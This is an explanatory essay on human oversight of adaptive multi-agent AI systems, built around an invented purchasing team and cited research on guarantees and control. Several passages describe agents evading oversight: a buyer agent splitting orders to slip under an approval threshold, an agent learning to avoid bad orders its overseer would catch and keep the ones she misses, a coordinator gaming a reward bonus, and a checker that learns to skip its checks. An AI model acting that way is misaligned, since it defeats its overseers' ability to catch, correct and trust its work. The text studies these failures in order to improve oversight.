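# Human oversight of adaptive multi-agent AI systems and what it guarantees

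## Agents that adapt to one another, and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. A program that reads an inbox, looks up a price, sends an email and acts on the reply is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only drafts an email on request is not. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another, and it is adaptive if their behaviour changes with training, memory or experience. The agents may have different aims. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of language-model agents whose objectives are cooperative, competitive or mixed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a broad definition of human oversight as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the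 authority to influence the system's actions or their effects.

In an invented example, a firm buys its workshop supplies through three agents. A planner agent reads the stock levels and decides what the firm needs and by when. A buyer agent collects quotes from suppliers and places orders. A checker agent compares each order with the budget and the purchasing rules, then approves it or sends it back. One human manager gives the team its tasks and is responsible for its spending.

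### The Markov game

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores, for one agent, what happened at a step. The joint action is the combination of actions that all the agents take at that step. The standard model that combines these is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which dates to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. Littman (1994) proposed it as the framework for agents that learn alongside one another in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

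In the notation of *The Oversight Game* (2025), the game has a set of agents $\{1, \dots, n\}$, a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$. At each step, in state $s$, every agent $i$ draws an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$, and these actions form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the reward function $R_i(s, a)$ gives agent $i$'s reward. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own discounted rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

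Both $P$ and $R_i$ take the whole joint action as input, so no agent's choice alone determines the next state or that agent's reward. In the purchasing team, the state might be the stock on the shelves, the open orders and the money left in the month's budget. The planner might lose reward when a shelf is empty, while the buyer might gain it from low prices and the checker from catching broken rules. Real agents rarely see the full state, so *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets each policy depend on that agent's history of observations. The buyer, for example, sees quotes but not the stock on the shelves. Language-model agents tend to have written instructions instead of an explicit reward, so this formal model fits them only loosely, but outcomes still depend on every agent's actions.

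### Three ways in which the team can change

Retraining changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that an agent runs on. The company that trains the model does this between versions, using data that may include what users approved, corrected or rated. Suppose the company behind the buyer agent collects six months of managers' decisions from all its customers and trains the next version to propose the kind of order that managers approve. The company then releases the change on a known date, and it reaches every customer who installs the update.

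An agent can also change a great deal while its weights stay the same. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system made up of a model, a harness (the software around the model that handles prompts, memory, tools and credentials), an environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. It cites Reflexion, a method in which an agent keeps written feedback on its failures and does better on later attempts without any update to its weights. In the purchasing firm, the IT department connects the buyer to a new supplier portal, and the manager adds an instruction to prefer suppliers within 100 kilometres. The buyer itself stores a note that one supplier cuts its prices on the last day of the month, and nobody at the firm ever has to read that note.

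Agents also adjust to one another while they run. The checker sends back orders above €5,000 far more often than smaller ones, and after enough refusals the buyer starts to split large purchases in two. The checker's memory fills with small orders that turned out well, and it examines small orders less closely. Goods arrive sooner, so the planner lets stocks run lower. These changes may be stored in the same memory files as any other note, or only in the messages of the current conversation. Mutual adjustment differs from other changes because each agent is responding to another, and the team can drift a long way without anyone altering a setting. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of how agents change through training, memory and skills, lists shifting policies among the persistent problems for agents that learn alongside one another.

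### Why each agent's surroundings move

Most of the theory of learning by reward uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, a Markov game with one player. Its transition and reward functions never change. Littman observed that other agents can appear in this model only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

If the other agents' behaviour really is fixed, the simplification does no harm. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out the case: hold every other policy still, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary decision process in which the others' behaviour is averaged into the transitions,

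$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The other agents' policies $\pi_j$ stand inside the formula. When they change, $P_i$ generally changes with them, even though, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses, the underlying environment $P$ may have stayed exactly the same.

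As a hypothetical example, the buyer places orders based on a single quote, and the checker sends back one in ten of them. A single-quote order therefore has a 0.9 chance of going through. After one bad purchase, the checker stores a note that single quotes are suspect and starts sending back nine in ten. The chance drops to 0.1, even though the supplier, stock and order are the same. What the buyer learned over months is now wrong. If it responds by collecting three quotes each time, orders take longer, and the planner's estimate of delivery times becomes inaccurate too.

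Adaptation can also remove a mathematical guarantee for Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the future reward that each action in each state leads to. Littman restates the result that these estimates converge to the true values, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and blends in new estimates slowly enough. The result assumes an environment whose behavior doesn't change over time. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, once the other agents change their policies between episodes, the values the agent is trying to estimate change too, and the guarantee no longer holds. Better programming does not restore it, because the problem is the choice of model.

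Littman's experiment shows how large the effect can be. He trained agents for a million steps in a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. An agent trained with Q-learning against a randomly moving opponent won 99.4% of its games against such an opponent. He then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the agent won no games against that challenger. Agents trained with Littman's minimax-Q, which prepares for the worst possible opponent, still won 35.0% and 37.5% against their challengers. Part of the collapse is peculiar to this game, because Q-learning looks for policies without any randomness, and every such attack on this grid has a perfect defence. Two players with directly opposed goals are also very different from a purchasing team. Even so, a good score against one set of agents did not predict the score against an agent that had learned since.

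The people around adaptive agents also adapt. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for cases where deploying a policy changes the transitions or rewards because others respond to it. Those who respond include humans and institutions as well as other algorithms, and the paper notes that an AI system can be updated in days, while an organisation needs months to adapt. It also argues, from theory rather than measurement, that the harder an agent exploits past regularities, the faster others make those regularities obsolete. The milder claim that people adjust to an agent's behaviour needs little proof, since a manager who has seen a month of faultless orders reads the next one differently.

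### Developer, deployer, user, overseer

The developer trains the models, or builds the agents and designs how they work together. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets its permissions. The user gives the system tasks, corrections and ratings. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop the system. In the example, a software company is the developer and the firm is the deployer. The firm decides how much the buyer may spend and which portals it can reach.

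The manager is both user and overseer, which is common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents typically ask the user for approval as they work, so the person who wants the job finished also has to judge whether each step is safe. Other people have no role but still bear the consequences, such as a supplier whose orders stop because of a note in the buyer's memory. Zhu and Cai therefore distinguish these people from the delegator and argue that they need their own channels for complaint and remedy.

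### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for an overseer's position build on the phrase "human in the loop", which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to keep an automated machine from doing harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises an action of great consequence; a 2012 Human Rights Watch report sorted weapons by whether a person must start the attack, can abort it or takes no part. In machine learning, the human supplies data, for instance by labelling the examples for which a model's predictions are least certain.

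The approval step in the purchasing software can do three different jobs, since it may stop a bad order, authorise a good one and provide training data for the next buyer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) write that early research on the remote control of machines had a literal loop, in which information flowed in from sensors and instructions flowed back to actuators. They find no such return path in most decision-making systems, and they add that a loop designed for learning was never designed for oversight. They call it humanwashing to use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be.

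Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture of a loop with a causal test that amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no action follows, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the action goes ahead but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. An older scale of automation levels puts "executes if the human approves" only one step below "gives the human limited time to veto", but Baum and Laux consider the person's role different in kind at those two steps.

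A person over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results in aggregate afterwards. Baum and Laux classify these activities as the anticipatory and asynchronous forms of being "on the loop", while other taxonomies give the position its own name. This role differs from ordinary product design because the person sets the limits for one particular deployment and can revise them after seeing the results. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) relates the role to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of what a supervisor of automation does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. The person over the loop does the planning, teaching and learning, while the person on the loop monitors and intervenes.

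Suppose the purchasing team places 200 orders a day. The figures in the table are as invented as the firm.

| Position | What the manager sees | When she can act | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | One order at a time, with the buyer's reasons | Before the order goes out; it waits for her | Three minutes an order, or ten hours a day; orders stall when she is away |
| On the loop | A live list of orders, each sent after 15 minutes unless she cancels it | During those 15 minutes | Few clicks, but her attention all day |
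| Over the loop | Budget and rules beforehand, weekly totals and samples afterwards | Before the week starts and after it ends | Half a day to write the rules, an hour every Friday; an order sent on Monday is beyond recall |

One manager cannot spend ten hours a day on review, which creates pressure to take the human out of the loop. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. Baum and colleagues argue that when agents take many small steps, reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing aggregates is too coarse to prevent harms whose pattern becomes clear only afterwards. They want oversight to rely more on limits set in advance, with conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to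 a person.

Whether an approval gate counts as oversight depends on the definition. Baum and Laux define oversight in the full sense as a corrective role that requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene, so a routine signature does not qualify. Mitchell and colleagues use the word for any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override a system, including approval. The broader definition is more practical, as long as readers do not take "oversight" to mean good oversight.

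The same person can hold different positions for different decisions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though the driver may have set the braking sensitivity beforehand. The purchasing manager could likewise approve every order above €5,000, monitor the smaller ones as they go through, and set the monthly budget.

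Under that arrangement, how much she can notice of the buyer's habit of splitting orders depends on where she looks. At the gate she sees fewer large orders than before, all in good shape. On the live list she might spot two orders for the same bolts a few minutes apart, if she is watching it. The monthly totals would show the habit plainly, with twice as many orders just under €5,000 and the same overall spending, but by then the orders have gone out.

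## What it means for oversight to guarantee something

The company that built the purchasing agents promises the firm that no order above €5,000 will go out without the manager's approval. This promise depends on unstated conditions. The agents must have no other way to order, such as a supplier's website that has the firm's card on file. The software must also hold large orders while the manager is on holiday, instead of releasing them after a day. Splitting a large order into two orders below €5,000 doesn't break the promise, because it covers only orders above that amount.

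A guarantee has three parts: a property, a set of assumptions and a strength. The property is what should be true of the system, here that no order above €5,000 goes out unapproved. The assumptions are the conditions under which it is true. The strength is whether it holds always, with a stated probability, or on average under those conditions. If $B$ is the bad event, an "always" guarantee rules $B$ out. A probabilistic guarantee means that $\Pr(B) \le \delta$ for some small $\delta$, and an average one limits the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le c$. A low average loss can still include a large single loss. A firm whose bad orders cost it €200 a month, averaged over five years, may have lost all €12,000 in one afternoon.

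*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a probabilistic guarantee that involves a person. In conformal prediction, a classifier proposes a set of answers, rather than one, that contains the right answer with at least a preset probability. The system acts by itself when the set has one member, and a person decides when it has several. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the cases used to calibrate the method. For a buyer whose suppliers and fellow agents keep changing, that assumption can fail without any sign on the screen, and the stated probability then no longer applies.

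A probabilistic guarantee also weakens as a task gets longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into units, such as a coding agent's cycle of editing, testing and retrying. If each unit is correct with probability at least $p$, given that all the earlier ones were, then all $L$ units are correct with probability at least $p^L$. At $p = 0.95$, this bound is about 51% for 13 units and 0.6% for 100.

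### Five properties that share a name

Someone who describes a system as "under human oversight" may mean any of five properties, and each can hold while something else goes badly wrong.

| Property | In the purchasing firm | What can go wrong while it holds |
|---|---|---|
| No action of a given kind happens without approval | The order system rejects any large order that lacks the manager's approval | She approves a bad order |
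| People can stop the system | One command halts all three agents | Nobody notices a reason to give it |
| Human intervention does not distort learning | Her refusals don't teach the buyer to hide orders from her | The buyer learns a bad habit from its own experience |
| The system outcome is acceptable | Shelves are full and spending is within budget | The firm was lucky, and nobody could have prevented a worse result |
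| Others can hold someone to account | A named person must explain a bad purchase and put it right | The money has gone |

The property about learning arises because an adaptive agent may learn from each override and change its behaviour to avoid or invite the next one. Existing theorems show when this doesn't happen, but they don't show whether the agent's goal was good.

Acceptable actions can also add up to an unacceptable outcome. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group, each time for a decent reason, such as a full slot or a marginal topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them. The group leader takes supervising students seriously and would never have agreed to this pattern, but no single refusal would have alarmed her. With several agents, there are more ways for this to happen.

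Accountability requires more than a good log. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), it requires a forum that can question the responsible party, judge the answer and demand a correction. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, for signs of such arrangements. Records of the agents' actions were clearly visible in 37 documents, but the placement of checkpoints was clear in only 6, recovery from a wrong action in 2 and a way to challenge an action in 1. They chose documents with detailed technical content, so the counts don't describe the field as a whole, and developers may have controls that they never publish. Still, an outsider relying on the published material would struggle to find out who could undo a mistake.

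### The argument for an approval gate

The usual case for having a person approve actions rests on three premises:

1. Coverage: every risky action reaches the overseer.
2. Blocking: no action that reaches the overseer proceeds without approval.
3. Judgement: the overseer approves only acceptable actions.

Coverage, judgement and blocking together guarantee that no unacceptable action happens, provided that "risky" includes everything unacceptable. Any unacceptable order then reaches the manager (coverage), she refuses it (judgement), and her refusal stops it (blocking).

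Coverage and blocking are properties of software, so engineers can list the routes by which an agent can act, test each one and sometimes prove that none bypasses the gate. Such a proof is relative to a model of the system and a specification, as Li and colleagues point out for formal verification in general. Someone still has to decide which actions count as risky, and a threshold such as €5,000 is a human guess. Judgement depends on the human overseer, and engineers cannot prove that she will be attentive. They have to observe her to find out how well she judges, and the answer can change with her workload.

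If coverage fails, oversight still protects against whatever does reach the gate. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a system with a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages. Its overseer may judge every deletion correctly, but her queue looks the same whether the agent sends no harmful messages or dozens. The buyer's split orders escape review through the same weakness, whether or not anything in the buyer represents the threshold as an obstacle.

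A failure of blocking has a different effect. Suppose the software releases any order that has waited for 24 hours. The manager now has a veto with a deadline, which moves her from in the loop to on the loop. She can still prevent any order she refuses within 24 hours, and she knows about the rest, so she can try to return the goods. If the software ignores her refusals altogether, she still knows about the orders but can't prevent any of them.

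If the manager misjudges an order, every order placed still has her approval, but the firm can no longer conclude that no unacceptable order gets through. Suppose the buyer proposes 20 unacceptable orders a week and the manager catches each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average two get through each week, and the chance that none does is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Replacing the invented 0.9 with a measured catch rate would still give only a probability. An adaptive buyer may also lower that rate, because if it learns from her decisions it will drop the bad orders she spots and keep the ones she misses.

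### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs to achieve it. Their definition has four conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, as does someone whose stop button is broken. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose this ability through boredom. Fitting intentions mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues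 give the example of a racist overseer of university admissions who has the power, knowledge and self-control but makes things worse by overriding the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

They define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On their account, the conditions other than intentions are exactly what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and "effective" without qualification means effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough.

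Sterz and colleagues count knowledge as sufficient if it is enough for the overseer to achieve her objectives, so it is partly true by definition that meeting the conditions reduces risk. A firm can't confirm that its manager is effective by using the four conditions as a checklist, because confirming that her knowledge is sufficient already requires evidence that she can recognise a bad order. The definition is more useful for finding faults. For example, it shows that a perfect gate supplies causal power and some of the knowledge, while the judgement premise depends on the rest of the knowledge and the other two conditions.

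Conflicting duties are one such fault. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must both invite the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings, but can only correct unfairness by inviting people who look less suitable. The purchasing manager is in a similar position if her bonus depends on full shelves, since every refusal delays a delivery. An overseer who has to file a report after each override may also let a wrong output pass to avoid justifying the change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that interface designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

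### The Dagstuhl framework

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, and adopted the four conditions as their account of what effective oversight depends on. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on the meeting. The full framework followed in March 2026 in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks sufficiently. Under this framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

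This shifts attention from what the overseer has to what oversight achieves, which is easier to measure because a firm can count harms but not fitting intentions. But to show that oversight reduced harm, the firm has to compare the result with what would have happened without the overseer. A year without harm may mean only that the agents proposed nothing dangerous. To tell the difference, the firm would need to plant bad orders among the real ones or compare similar teams with and without review.

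The framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available to the overseer in time and she notices them and interprets them correctly. A manager who receives every message between the agents, for example, has all the signs available but may not notice them. For an intervention to succeed, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having the authority and willingness to do so, and a workable intervention must exist at that moment. These preconditions are easier to inspect one by one than "epistemic access" as a whole.

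Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or halts a single output, as when a radiologist rewrites an AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may work in several layers, and an overseer who can't deal with a problem in one layer can pass it to another layer. More overseers do not automatically help, though. When the researchers tried their template on a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

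The paper's framework is the most detailed available, and it offers a way to organise the assumptions behind a guarantee. The paper states that the mere presence of overseers does not guarantee a reduction in risk and may create an illusion of control. It adds that the real-time oversight it mainly discusses may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, such as adaptive teams, and that these systems may need limits built in before deployment.

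### Meaningful human control

An older approach starts from the system instead of the overseer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that had spread through the debate on autonomous weapons without a clear meaning. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the causal chain but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

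Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and the relevant facts of the situation. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the appropriate way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. In the purchasing firm, suppose the manager drops a supplier over reports of forced labour, and there are the same reports about the supplier's sister company. A buyer that tracks her reason avoids both companies, while one that has only learned to leave out the first supplier's name places its next order with the sister company.

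The tracing condition, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates it, requires at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it to properly understand, in both technical and moral terms, how it behaves, what it can do and what effects it may have. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. According to *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022), the purpose is to avoid responsibility gaps, "situations in which no moral agent is responsible".

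Neither condition requires anybody to watch the system while it runs. A well-designed buyer could satisfy both without an approval gate, so meaningful control is not the same as human approval. The conditions also leave open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. A system can therefore satisfy both conditions and still produce an unacceptable outcome.

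*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) finds the original account unclear on whether this kind of control comes in degrees, whereas Sterz and colleagues state explicitly that effectiveness does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that in practice someone must set a threshold for how reliably a system responds to the relevant facts. The threshold matters a good deal for an adaptive team, since the agents may track the manager's reasons well at first and less well months later.

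### Two hard cases

Suppose a night supervisor has a button that halts all three purchasing agents at once, and a screen that shows only the word "running". The system fully satisfies the property that people can stop it. Sterz and colleagues would grant her causal power, since they count even pressing a stop button for fun as a real option. But she has no epistemic access, so on their account she is neither effective nor morally responsible for the harm she fails to prevent. In the Dagstuhl framework, she has an intervention available but lacks the information. Meaningful human control might still be present if the agents track the right reasons and their designers understand them, but the supervisor contributes nothing to it. Zhu and Cai warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and doing so here would be a clear example of that mistake. The button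 becomes useful when she learns of a problem from outside the system, for example when a supplier calls to question an order for 9,000 boxes of screws.

If the manager instead receives complete and accurate information about every payment one minute after it has left the account, and no bank will recover it, she can't prevent any payment she is told about. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". She still has the knowledge and power to affect tomorrow's payments, so the same arrangement that fails as real-time oversight may work as systemic oversight.

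Late information can also support accountability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft swerves automatically to avoid collisions. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects that check, he can be responsible for a later accident. If he did his part, the engineers or inspectors he relied on may be responsible instead. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that how to divide responsibility between operators and designers is debated. Baum and colleagues also distinguish answerability from blame. A person who delegates work to an agent owes others an explanation of the limits she set, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The manager who accepted a payment system with late notices has to explain that choice, even though nobody can blame her for the particular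 payment.

In the reliability model of Li and colleagues, what a check guarantees depends heavily on whether an act is reversible. For 100 units of work at $p = 0.95$, with a reviewer who repairs a faulty state with probability at least 0.99, a single check at the end leaves a risk of failure of at most 1%. With a check after every 13 units, the risk that at least one of the eight checks fails is at most 3.8%, though this measures a different event. Both figures assume that the reviewer can repair what she finds. Where she can't, as with the payments, the firm is left with the bound for uncorrected work, which is 0.6% for getting all 100 units right. Li and colleagues therefore want checks before irreversible actions.

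### Is human judgement indispensable?

Li and colleagues argue that autonomous systems which serve human purposes need human judgement. They begin with a limit on monitoring. Suppose two runs of a system leave the same internal record, but the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must classify both runs the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't correct the error. Their example is a paper's bibliography, where an invented reference can look just like a real one and only a search of the published literature can tell them apart. In the purchasing firm, the buyer's log might contain the entry "40 boxes delivered" whether or not the boxes arrived.

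They also show that, for a sufficiently broad class of programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program will keep a fixed goal forever. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Checks during operation are therefore necessary, and they need information from outside the record. Someone must also decide what the goal is and when to change it. In their view, people and institutions confer the right to do so under their own rules. An AI system can advise on the goal, but it can't acquire that right by being good at analysis.

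The best objection is that the mathematics shows a need for outside information, which doesn't have to come from a human. A weighing scale at the loading bay can establish whether the boxes came, and a database can confirm a reference. Li and colleagues concede this, accepting that designers can automate checks once they have validated them. They cite experiments in which a weaker, trusted model with a small budget of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer. They also concede that human checks can do harm. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that humans and AI together did better than humans alone but on average worse than the better of the two alone, so adding a person to an accurate system may make it less accurate.

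They reply that every automated check applies a standard that somebody chose. The firm can't learn from the scale whether it should still be buying those boxes. This reply is fair, but it defends a narrower claim than the word "indispensable" suggests. That claim also follows largely from their decision to consider only systems that serve human purposes. It supports keeping a person over the loop, with the authority to set and revise the goals. Whether the manager should also approve each order depends on how well she does it.

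## How developers and users shape what the agents learn

When the developer retrains the agents on managers' decisions, the purchasing manager becomes one of several people who influence what the agents learn, and she probably knows the least about how her influence works.

### Who can change what

The developer chooses what counts as success. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models after their initial general training. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on good answers that people or existing models wrote. The model then produces new answers, which OpenAI rates using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes the higher-rated answers more likely, so what the model learns depends partly on which signals OpenAI chooses and how it weights them.

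Developers can get the reward wrong in more ways when they train a team of agents than when they train one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a coordinating agent that earns a bonus for running helpers in parallel and learns to start helpers that do no useful work.

The developer also picks the training data, which determines the situations the agents meet before release. A buying agent trained only on orders that went through has never seen a refusal. The developer also decides whether the agents train together or one at a time. Training one agent while the others stay fixed gives it a stable problem, but only until the next agent's turn. The agents may also share the same weights. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, a system in which a planning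 agent and a reasoning agent share one model and differ only in their written role instructions, so training one also changes the other.

Which agents are allowed to communicate also affects what they learn. For example, a checker can discover that the buyer split a large order if it receives the planner's original request, but not if it sees only the finished orders. After release, the developer decides when to update the model and on what data. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in the first year after launch. Changes that agents make to themselves between updates need separate controls.

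The deployer usually chooses the agents' tools, memory and permissions and leaves their weights unchanged. These choices still affect later training because they limit what the agents experience. If the firm allows the buying agent to use only two suppliers, a year of its records will contain nothing about a third. Memory can also strengthen a habit that came from training. OpenAI saw that, in some cases, stored information about a user made its model more flattering, but it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

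A user's instructions, corrections, approvals and ratings differ mainly in how widely they affect the agents. An instruction takes effect at once for the agents that receive it. A correction fixes one order and may be stored in an agent's memory, while an approval lets one order go out. A rating may have no immediate effect. But once the developer adds corrections, approvals and ratings to the training data, they can change every customer's agents. Agents can also learn from interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. If so, the people who do most of the checking also have the least say over how their checks are used in training.

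### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two results is better than to give each a consistent score. Developers can therefore show someone two runs and ask which she prefers. A run $\tau$ is the record of a task from start to finish, with every state and joint action. Let $R(\tau)$ be the sum of the rewards along it. The usual model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 a logistic function of the difference in reward:

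$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

When two runs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward run a 73% chance, and a difference of 4 gives it a 98% chance. The developer uses this formula to infer the rewards from many comparisons. An algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, and the agents then train to maximise that function.

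The formula uses only differences in reward. A manager who chooses the less bad of two terrible weeks of purchasing produces the same label as one who chooses the better of two excellent weeks. The model also assumes that all the choices reflect a single stable reward. If a tired manager picks almost at random, the fitted rewards for good and bad runs will be similar.

Each comparison carries little information because it covers a whole run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards learned from such comparisons tend to concentrate on a few steps. They also warn that the learned reward may favour the opening of a run over the work that follows, because expert teams often open with the same fixed moves. Their remedy is to penalise sudden jumps in predicted reward between neighbouring steps.

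The multi-agent formulation gives each agent $i$ its own reward $r_i(s, a)$, which depends on the joint action, and its own label for every pair of runs. In the purchasing firm, this would mean three labels per comparison, one each for the planner, the buyer and the checker, but a manager who compares two weeks of purchasing and prefers the second gives only one.

### One rating for two agents

Suppose a writer agent drafts product descriptions and a checker agent compares them with the data sheet. The writer gets 80% of its drafts right. The checker can either read a draft and fix any error in it or pass it on unread. A user rates the published text 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

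One morning the writer produces a correct draft, the checker passes it on unread, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. If the developer gives the same reward to both agents, this single rating makes good drafting more likely and skipping the check more likely too. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, propose crediting each agent with the difference it made:

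$$\Delta_i = R - R_{\neg i},$$

where $R$ is the team's reward and $R_{\neg i}$ is what the team would have earned without agent $i$.

| Draft | Checker | Rating, and shared reward for the checker | Difference the checker made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes it unread | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | Reads it | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Passes it unread | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Reads and repairs it | 1 | 1 |

The shared reward is less misleading than that morning suggests. Reading earns the checker 1 on average and skipping earns 0.8, so over many ratings the shared reward still favours reading. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal, 2026) proves more generally that giving every agent the team's reward pushes each one in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise, because each agent's reward also depends on the luck of the others. The credit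 in the last column gives reading the same average advantage, 0.2, with less noise. The paper also shows that such signals can help only by lowering noise.

The noise matters more as the writer improves. If 80% of drafts are right, the chance that ten unread drafts in a row are all right is about 11%. If 98% are right, the chance is about 13% even for a hundred unread drafts, and the checker learns almost nothing from the ratings about the value of reading. Suppose users also mark down slower work, so that reading a draft lowers the checker's reward by 0.05. The average reward is then 0.98 for skipping and 0.95 for reading, which favours a checker that does nothing, and more ratings won't correct this.

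Dividing credit takes more work, because the user would also have to rate the unchecked draft to judge what the checker added. The writer's contribution can't be judged this way, since no text would remain without the writer. Li, Tian and colleagues worked with maths problems, where a program marks the answers. One agent reasoned and a second gave the final answer. With their main training method, counterfactual credit beat shared reward for all four models on the MATH500 test, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller set of contest problems, three of the models gained at least 10 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With another training method, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0% with shared reward. The counterfactual runs also used extra marking, so the comparison slightly favours them.

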